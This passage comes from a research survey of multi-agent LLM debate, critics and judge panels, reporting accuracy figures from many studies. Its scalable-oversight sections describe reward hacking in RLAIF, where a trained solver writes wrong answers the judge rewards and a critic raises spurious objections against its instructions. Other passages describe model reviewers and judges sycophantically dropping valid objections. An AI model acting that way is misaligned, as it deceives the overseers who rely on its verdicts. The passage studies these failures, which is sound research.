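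The regulated debate also beat a plain vote of three agents, averaging 72.3% to the vote's 65.2% over four mathematics tests and 73.7% to 68.2% over four sets of other questions. It also beat the average score of a 16-answer vote. The comparison somewhat favours the debate, because the vote had no training on questions with known answers. The debate also used more than twice as many tokens as the three-agent vote.

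The rates in the table cannot explain that gain by themselves. In a group of three, a lone agent that joins the other two does not change the group's answer. The vote improves only if agents in a wrong majority change their answers, and a lone correct agent that keeps its answer gives them more chances to do so.

In one published debate, the question gave a formula containing 1/(4π)⁶ and asked how many loops the corresponding physics diagram had. One agent correctly said three, and the other two said six. In the next round, the program hid the peers' answers from the correct agent but let both peers read its answer. One of them then worked out that each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the formula implies three loops. The other agent changed its answer to three a round later.

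### Overruling the majority

A group can also keep the debate as it is and change how it counts the final answers. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions. The agents finished divided two against one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those cases. Always choosing its answer would have been wrong in the other 511, but a rule that chose it only when it was right could have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

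He and colleagues trained a classifier, a small statistical program, to predict from the record of a debate whether the minority was right. It used 22 features, including how many endorsements each side received, who changed sides, and whether the minority introduced new arguments. GPT-4o supplied eight of these features, such as a score for each side's reasoning, without seeing the correct answer. For comparison, GPT-4o also acted as an arbiter, reading the debate and choosing the answer itself.

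| Who decides | Reversals to a right answer | Reversals to a wrong answer | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | 42.7 |

The arbiter rescued more right answers than the classifier but made many more mistakes. He and colleagues calculated that the arbiter lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, while the classifier raised it by 1.71. They counted every reversal to a wrong answer as a loss, but the majority may have been wrong too, in which case the reversal didn't change accuracy. The arbiter may therefore have lowered accuracy by less than 1.37 points.

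This test covers both right and wrong majorities. The classifier beat a plain vote taken after the debate, but He and colleagues do not compare it with a vote on the agents' first answers. They also chose the classifier's confidence threshold separately for each question set, using the same predictions on which they then measured its success, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. With one threshold for all six sets, the best gain was 1.08 points.

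The classifier's most useful features were the endorsement counts. The lone agent's answer was more likely to be worth reconsidering when its reasoning received nearly as much support during the debate as the majority's. Even without GPT-4o's ratings, the classifier gained 1.43 points.

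## Can a model judge or critic tell which side is right?

When GPT-4o overruled the majority in other models' debates, it chose the right answer less than half the time. Prasad and Nguyen's jury of models was also too unreliable to pick winners. Irving and colleagues assume that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, and judged debate works only if this holds for the particular judge.

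### What a judge can learn from an argument

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, express what an ideal judge learns as a sum:

log-odds after the debate = log-odds before + *l*(A) + *l*(B)

Each *l* is the logarithm of the probability of a debater's message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a judge starts by giving a claim a 50% chance of being true. If a debater can find a good argument for 60% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, hearing a good argument doubles the odds, and the judge should now give the claim a 67% chance of being true. If the debater can find an equally good argument for any claim, the ratio is 1 and the argument should not change the odds. Real judges can do worse, because an argument that carries no information may still persuade them.

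As with groups in consensus debate, a judge that starts with more right answers has more that debate can turn wrong. If a judge starts out right 85% of the time, debate improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than about 5.7 times the share of right answers it spoils (0.85/0.15). For a judge that starts at 50%, the first share only has to be larger than the second.

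Debate's early successes came from experiments in which the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped weaker model judges more than consultancy did, the usual comparison, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. More persuasive debaters helped the judges further.

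Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the method to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gain came from revealing hidden evidence rather than from better checking of the arguments.

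### People and models judging the same kind of debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges and weaker AI judges without hiding a passage from either. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aviation. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of each pair in three speeches of up to 100 words. The judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score both before and after reading the debate.

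In five experiments, 507 people took part, and judges also conferred in two of them. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain.

The rise to 57.6% is unlikely to be chance. However, the percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Chance could also explain the debate group's 8.9-point lead over the consultancy group. A third group read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic, and scored 58.4%, which is not reliably above 50% either.

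People were right more often when they were confident after a debate. In the basic experiment and the one where people later conferred, 61.3% of the judgments made straight after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

The model judges started with much more knowledge. The table shows their percentage accuracy when the researchers gave them no prior belief.

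| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant at the 5% level. The *p*-value for Claude Sonnet 4's loss is just above that threshold (*p* = 0.068), but its 7.8-point loss under consultancy is significant. Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate after debate, though not significantly.

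These results do not show that people are better than models at weighing arguments. Suppose a debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and turns 15% of its right answers wrong. A judge that starts at 41.3% accuracy, as the human group did, would rise to 58.6%, while one that starts at 85.3%, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, would fall to 78.4%. Both figures are close to the actual results, so the difference in starting knowledge could account for most of the contrast between the human group and Claude Sonnet 4. All the larger models also ended with far higher accuracy than the people.

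Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by putting a true or false general belief into each model's instructions, which lowered average accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was given, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

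Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction. The results are also somewhat uncertain because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them.

### When a critic helps the judge

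Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. In the debates, a proposer wrote and defended an answer to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. A critic running on the same model read the answer and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

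The metric for judges is macro-F1, which scores performance on correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two. A judge that approves every answer can still have high plain accuracy. If 70% of answers are correct, it is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41 out of 100.

The table shows how much debate improved this score over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts from a sample of the cases it got right.

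| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain (points) | Checked in consultancy (%) | Checked in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

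The first three gains are significant, but the last two results are not distinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two it was no better at this, although it was better than the judge at solving the problems. The judges in those two pairings also checked less after the critic spoke, and tended to summarise its objection as testimony.

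The critic's advantage and the judge's checking failed together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. It also included only five pairings, and the first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the rate of these approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of wrongly rejected answers stayed roughly the same. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the extra text and computing time were not the cause.

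A single critique was enough for the judges in the successful pairings. They gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals.

Those judges' scores were also within three points of the critics' own, so on these tasks a system could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. A judge is worth keeping because a critic may be dishonest, but these critics were not trained to win.

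### Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied debaters that do have such training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model may learn to write wrong answers that the judge scores highly, a failure called reward hacking.

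Their solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

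Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the last two (2.1 of 4.7 points).

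That gain is small, but with debate the solver also stayed close to its best accuracy as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because people who train a model without an answer key cannot tell when its accuracy has peaked.

Letting the solver reply to the critic in an extra round made no difference with the ordinary judge. It helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. This need not conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing, since their successful judges could check claims for themselves and their debaters had no training.

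Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a judge, and Kenton and colleagues expect them to do so unless the training restrains them. In early trials, the critic came to win almost every problem until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. These limits, of up to 150 words, also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They report that in a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections.

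Debate helped model judges most clearly when the debaters had something the judge lacked, either access to a passage or a better ability to recognise wrong answers. In the training experiment, the solver started slightly worse than the judge at mathematics but soon overtook it. The gap can also be too large, because a very weak judge may be unable to follow or check the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have been too weak to judge Claude Opus 4.5, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus in ability for debate to help. They did not vary the gap directly, so this remains a guess.

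### A confident falsehood against a calm truth

A judge that cannot check an argument may judge it by its tone. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, set a neutral explanation of the right answer against a forceful defence of a wrong one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for instance, the persuasive side replied "Absolutely not" and said sharks have a unique immune system. In each of five versions of the experiment, a single model of 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote both answers and judged them.

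Their main measure divides the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 on those three and 0.6 on the other seven. Its score is 2.7 divided by 6.9, or 39%, which is higher than its plain error rate of 30% because it was more confident when it was wrong.

All five judges sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Phi-4 was one of the largest models tested but also the most confident judge when wrong, so size did not guarantee well-founded confidence. Most judges scored best when each side could write about 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may omit detail a judge needs, and long ones may leave more room for rhetoric.

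The experiment does not show that the confident tone caused the errors, because the false answer was always the forceful one. The judge may also have already held some of the misconceptions. One question asked for a historic Spanish football club whose name begins with "Real". The right answer was Real Union, but a judge could easily have preferred Real Madrid without any persuasion. Claims of certainty made Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers less persuasive, though those peers offered no arguments.

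### Competing, agreeing or collaborating

If rewarding models for winning encourages misleading arguments, different instructions might produce more useful ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. In the competitive style, two models defended opposite answers to a judge. In the consensus style, they tried to agree. In the collaborative style, which the researchers devised, they were told to supply missing evidence, accept each other's good points and back their claims with quotations, which a program checked for exact matches.

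The table gives averages over ten runs of three tasks. The score, F2, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a missed mistake more than a false alarm. When a style needed a judge, the first debater's model acted as the judge.

| First debater | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
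| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate scored by far the lowest in every row of the table because its judges missed many mistakes. Its score also depended most on which model judged. Swapping the roles of GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed it by nine points, but changed the other two scores by less than one. On questions where the models had first disagreed, a separate rater found that competitive debaters made the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence. Chen and colleagues also describe these debaters as overconfident, much as Prasad and Nguyen found.

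Competitive debate scored lower than the collaborative method partly because of its rules. One debater had to deny a mistake even when both models had noticed it, whereas the collaborative method skipped the debate if the models agreed at the start. Letting competitive debaters skip those cases raised their scores, but never to the collaborative level.

The advantage of collaboration over consensus is less certain. F2 gives a high score to a judge that flags every response. If 60% of the responses contained mistakes, such a judge would score 88. F1 gives equal weight to missed mistakes and false alarms. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the collaborative and consensus styles had nearly equal F1 scores (76.3 against 76.1 with one judge and 76.1 against 76.3 with the other). Competitive debate still scored lower, at 60.1 and 73.4.

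Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone cannot guarantee that the judge learns anything. They model debate as "cheap talk", in which sending a message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Their model always has an equilibrium in which the messages are unrelated to the truth, and neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues' more hopeful argument relies on a judge who can check the final steps of a well-played debate, so the two results are compatible. Elasky and colleagues' evidence suggests that how much debate helps depends largely on checking by the judge.

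### Critics that press a wrong objection

A critic can also send its objections back to the model that wrote the answer, which may then revise it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Three different models each served as critic for the same solutions, accepting or rejecting each one with a written explanation. Gemini revised every rejected solution once.

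| Critic | Wrong answers it rejected | Right answers it rejected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the author's own model) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 of its right answers, about a third. As the author, it kept 15 of the 18, and the three it changed all became wrong. This stubbornness protected its final accuracy, which would have been 43%, below the score without any critic, if it had given up all 18.

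The critic from another model family, gpt-oss-20B, led to 12 repairs and spoiled no correct answers. It did significantly better than no critic, but not significantly better than self-review. The experiment included only one capable critic from another family, so it cannot separate the effect of family from the effect of skill. Also, 16% of the critic's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances, which may have hidden some wrong objections.

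Training can teach a critic to object even when doing so violates its instructions. In one version of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

The researchers then used the true answers to reward honest criticism. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge, so testing the critic alone would overstate its usefulness.

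Writing a critique may mislead the judge that writes it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that write a critique before their verdict with judges that write it afterwards. Models trained on the judges' scores generally performed better when the verdict came first. The paper suggests, but does not test, that an inaccurate critique may steer a weaker judge towards the wrong verdict.

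### Critics that drop an objection

The opposite danger is that a critic finds a real fault but withdraws the criticism when the author disagrees. The closest evidence comes from peer review. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each model scored the paper again after receiving a confident rebuttal with no new evidence.

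On a ten-point scale, the average score rose by 0.42 with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. Most papers' scores rose (the article gives both 81% and 89%), and none fell. For a loose comparison, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of the same conference in 2024 and 2025, in which 75% to 81% of review scores stayed the same after the authors' replies and 17% to 23% rose. Those replies could include real evidence, so the model reviewers' readiness to raise their scores looks worse.

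But the experiment did not establish whether the original criticisms were valid. If an objection was unfair, the reviewer was right to drop it and raise its score. The experiment also never had the model score the paper again without reading a reply, so some of the increase may come from asking the model twice.

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check on whether such changes improve reviews, by comparing model reviewers' recommendations with the conference's real decisions on 1,963 papers. For each of three reviewer personas, the F1 score against those decisions fell by 5 to 10 points after the reviewer read a reply from a model playing the author. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, but the replies could also promise improvements such as further experiments, and the reviewers may have given credit for those promises. Real decisions are also an imperfect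 standard, since human reviewers often disagree.

No known study directly tests whether model critics drop valid objections more readily than invalid ones. Such a test would need objections of known validity, some replies that answer them and some that only sound as if they do, and a control with no reply. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes Rebuttal Bench, a benchmark that could supply some of this material. It gives a model real reviews and authors' replies and asks whether each concern is resolved, partly resolved, unresolved or deflected. Some of the replies are fluent but substitute weaker evidence for what the reviewer requested. However, the model is assessing someone else's dispute, and a critic under pressure to withdraw its own objection might behave differently.

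## What happens when model judges discuss their verdicts?

Because a single model judge makes mistakes, developers often have several judges assess the same answer and combine their verdicts by voting or averaging. In some of these judge panels, the judges have no contact with one another. In others, they read one another's verdicts and revise their own. Even before any discussion, agreement among the judges can be weak evidence that their verdict is correct.

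### How many independent votes a panel has

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

The calculation of effective votes starts with the correlation between two judges' mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 30% of items. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of items (0.3 × 0.3). If both are actually wrong on 17.2%, the correlation is (0.172 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.39. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 over all 36 pairs of judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*,

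effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Nine judges therefore have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from item to item about as much as it would with two independent judges.

A panel has as many effective votes as judges when *r* is 0, and only one when *r* is 1. With *r* at 0.391, five judges have 1.95 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

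The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and correct on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong together. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires knowing the right answers.

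Some of these mistakes may be defensible readings, since people disagreed about many of the pairs. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most strongly correlated mistakes of any two judges, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

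In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the same formula to judges that chose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the panel had 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, effective votes.

Stronger models made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. The table compares three panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

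| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Majority vote right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 10 | 3.75 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 93.3 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 3.83 | 91.5 |

The three frontier judges form the most accurate panel because each is usually right, even though together they amount to less than one and a half effective votes. Effective votes measure how much the judges add to one another, so a panel can have many and still be inaccurate. The ten-judge panel's score is somewhat low because ties, which made up 13% of its votes, counted as wrong.

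Shared mistakes also matter when researchers use a panel to compare two AI systems, because treating ten votes on one item as ten separate observations overstates the evidence. In 28% of Hossain and colleagues' samples from one category of questions, the difference between systems was statistically significant when the test counted every vote separately but not when it counted each item once. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

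### One round of discussion

Even a panel with few effective votes usually shows some disagreement, which can be a sign that a verdict is doubtful. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how much of this disagreement remains after discussion. Seven judges from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, assessed 600 solutions that other models had written for programming problems. A full set of automatic tests established which solutions were correct.

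Each judge first marked a solution as correct or incorrect on its own. In each of three further rounds, it read the other judges' anonymous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. The table covers the 291 solutions for which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous (%) | Number of 4–3 votes | Individual verdicts changed (%) | Majority right (%) |
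|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5 | 10 | – | 91.8 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 2 | 11.8 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 92.4 |

The first round of discussion produced 93% of the rise in unanimity. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, because the discussion corrected two of the panel's wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics answers, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts from one to seven.

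On the programming problems, the panel was wrong about 24 solutions before discussion, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and all of those votes were unanimous. Shu concludes that discussion removed the disagreement that had served as a warning for two-thirds of the errors.

That warning was weak, because about 60% of all the votes were split. Of the 176 split verdicts, 16 were wrong (9.1%), compared with 8 of the 115 unanimous ones (7.0%). How close the vote was turned out to be more informative. Over all 600 solutions, the majority was right in 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and in 85.5% of the others.

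### The contested cases that dropped out

Most of those close votes are missing from the table. If any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, Shu dropped the solution from that round onwards. This removed 277 of the 600 solutions in the first round of discussion. Before discussion, the panel had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the removed solutions, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. It had also been right about only 70.8% of the removed solutions, compared with 92.0% of the others.

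Shu follows the same solutions throughout. Comparing all 600 solutions before discussion with only the surviving solutions afterwards would show unanimity rising from 25.0% to 93.8%, which would overstate the effect by about 13 points because the surviving solutions were easier to agree on from the start.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But this check covered only 298 solutions, so it recovered few of the missing cases. The experiment shows how discussion affects fairly easy cases, but not whether judges would converge as quickly on hard ones, where a warning would be most useful.

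### What a second look does by itself

Shu also tested how much of the new agreement came from the exchange. In one version, the judges reconsidered without seeing anyone else's verdict, as in the no-peer controls for ordinary debate. In another, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning, and in a third, random verdicts with stock reasons. The table covers 280 solutions common to all the versions.

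| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous afterwards (%) | Share of the full rise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| Nothing from other judges | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 | 100 |

The judges were initially unanimous on 43.2% of these solutions. Most of the increase in unanimity came from having them reconsider without seeing their peers' responses. Seeing their peers' verdicts added about six percentage points, and seeing their peers' reasoning added another 4.3. The 4.3-point gain is probably not due to chance, but it may partly reflect the longer prompt rather than the quality of the arguments.

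The experiment does not show why judges converge when they reconsider alone. The judges had to give their verdict on the first line of the reply, before any explanation, so some first verdicts may have been hasty. Most of the solutions were correct, and judges that had wrongly suspected a mistake may have dropped the suspicion. Judges that reason before giving a verdict might converge less in the second round, because their first verdicts would be more careful. They might also follow their peers less, as Soffer and colleagues' models did when they reasoned first.

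In the full discussion, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had seen. This is not strong evidence of conformity, because a verdict here has only two values. A dissenter that changes its verdict for any reason joins the majority, so the figure mainly shows that the changes came from dissenters rather than from members of the majority.

The version with random verdicts could have given clearer evidence, but the random majority was usually "correct". Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' usual rate, so six such verdicts have a "correct" majority about 92% of the time and an "incorrect" majority only about 1% of the time. Shu reports that 89.5% of changed verdicts moved towards the random majority, and takes this to mean that judges follow whatever they see. But a general tendency to switch to "correct" when reconsidering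 could produce much the same result.

Individual transcripts do show deference. One judge found a real bug but then accepted the faulty program, explaining that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The judges also differed in how readily they changed their verdicts. On a comparable set of solutions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading its peers, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the judges by how often they changed their verdicts gave nearly the same order when the peers' verdicts were random.

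### Why an outside check stops mattering

A panel can include evidence from outside the judges, such as an automated check that runs some of the tests. Shu gave such a check one of the seven votes, in place of a judge. Replacing one vote can change the verdict only if the count is 4–3. If four judges accept a program and three reject it, replacing one of the four with a failed test reverses the verdict. If the count is 5–2, the program is still accepted, 4–3.

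The check ran a fifth of the tests. Shu substituted it for each of the seven judges in turn on all 291 solutions, making 2,037 trials. Before discussion, the substitution changed the verdict in eight trials, always from wrong to right. These trials came from two solutions on which the judges had split 4–3, where replacing any one of the four majority judges reversed the verdict. After one round of discussion, the substitution changed no verdicts. Two 4–3 votes remained, but the check evidently agreed with the majority in both.

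The practical loss in this experiment was small, because the check could correct only two of the panel's 24 errors. Giving a reliable test only one vote in seven also makes poor use of it. The benchmark counts a program as correct only if it passes every test, so any program that fails one is wrong. A rule that rejected all failing programs would work just as well after the judges had agreed.

The loss of disagreement matters more when checks are expensive or fallible and a system has to choose where to use them. Signals other than a close vote could also guide that choice, since the vote margin was not among the ten most important features in He and colleagues' classifier for overruling a majority. Shu recommends checking before any second look or discussion. A system can also record the first votes, so that disagreement can still serve as a warning after discussion.

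### Which judges change sides

In Shu's experiment, the majority was usually right, so joining it rarely did harm. Carro and colleagues set up panels in which the majority was wrong half the time. As in their tests of single judges, each judge's instructions gave it a true or false belief about the topic. Judges with one belief outnumbered those with the other by one. The judges read a debate, gave a verdict, exchanged views and then decided again.

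In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, deliberation narrowed the accuracy gap between judges with a true belief and judges with a false one. Accuracy fell from 97.1% to 84.7% among those with a true belief and rose from 3.9% to 15.3% among those with a false belief. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving average accuracy at about 50%.

Judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. The next table shows how often judges in the minority gave up right and wrong answers when the panel did not have to agree.

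| Panel | Gave up a right answer (%) | Gave up a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Among the copies, minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with right answers had reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They acknowledge that the judges may instead have held more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions. After accounting for confidence, they also found no statistically clear difference between right and wrong minorities.

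Judges in mixed panels became more accurate on average during deliberation, though only the result for seven judges is statistically clear. In mixed panels of that size, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies of the same model it fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

Diversity may not be the only reason the mixed panels improved. They included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had corrected false beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 after reading a debate, so all-Gemini panels might also have improved. The judges in mixed panels also had different personas, and the experiment did not include a simple vote among them. An improvement in the average judge does not always improve the majority, as Hao and colleagues' debates showed.

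Accuracy suffered most when judges had to reach consensus. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation. The drop came from panels in which most judges had a true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. A vote without deliberation was right 53.8% of the time, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 55.3%.

People did not benefit from deliberation either. In groups of two to four, they were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking it over. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time.

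### Strict and lenient judges

Many judges give scores, and often no test or fact can settle whether a score is right. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with human scores for 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries. In its main discussion format, a strict judge and a lenient judge, both running on the same model, scored a text from 1 to 5 on several criteria, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their scores over four rounds. The panel's score was the average of their final scores.

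The table gives averages over six models. "Error" is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance in points between the judge's score and the human score. "Ranking" is the correlation between the judge's and the people's rankings of the texts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judges | Essays: error | Essays: ranking | Summaries: error | Summaries: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
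| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, with discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

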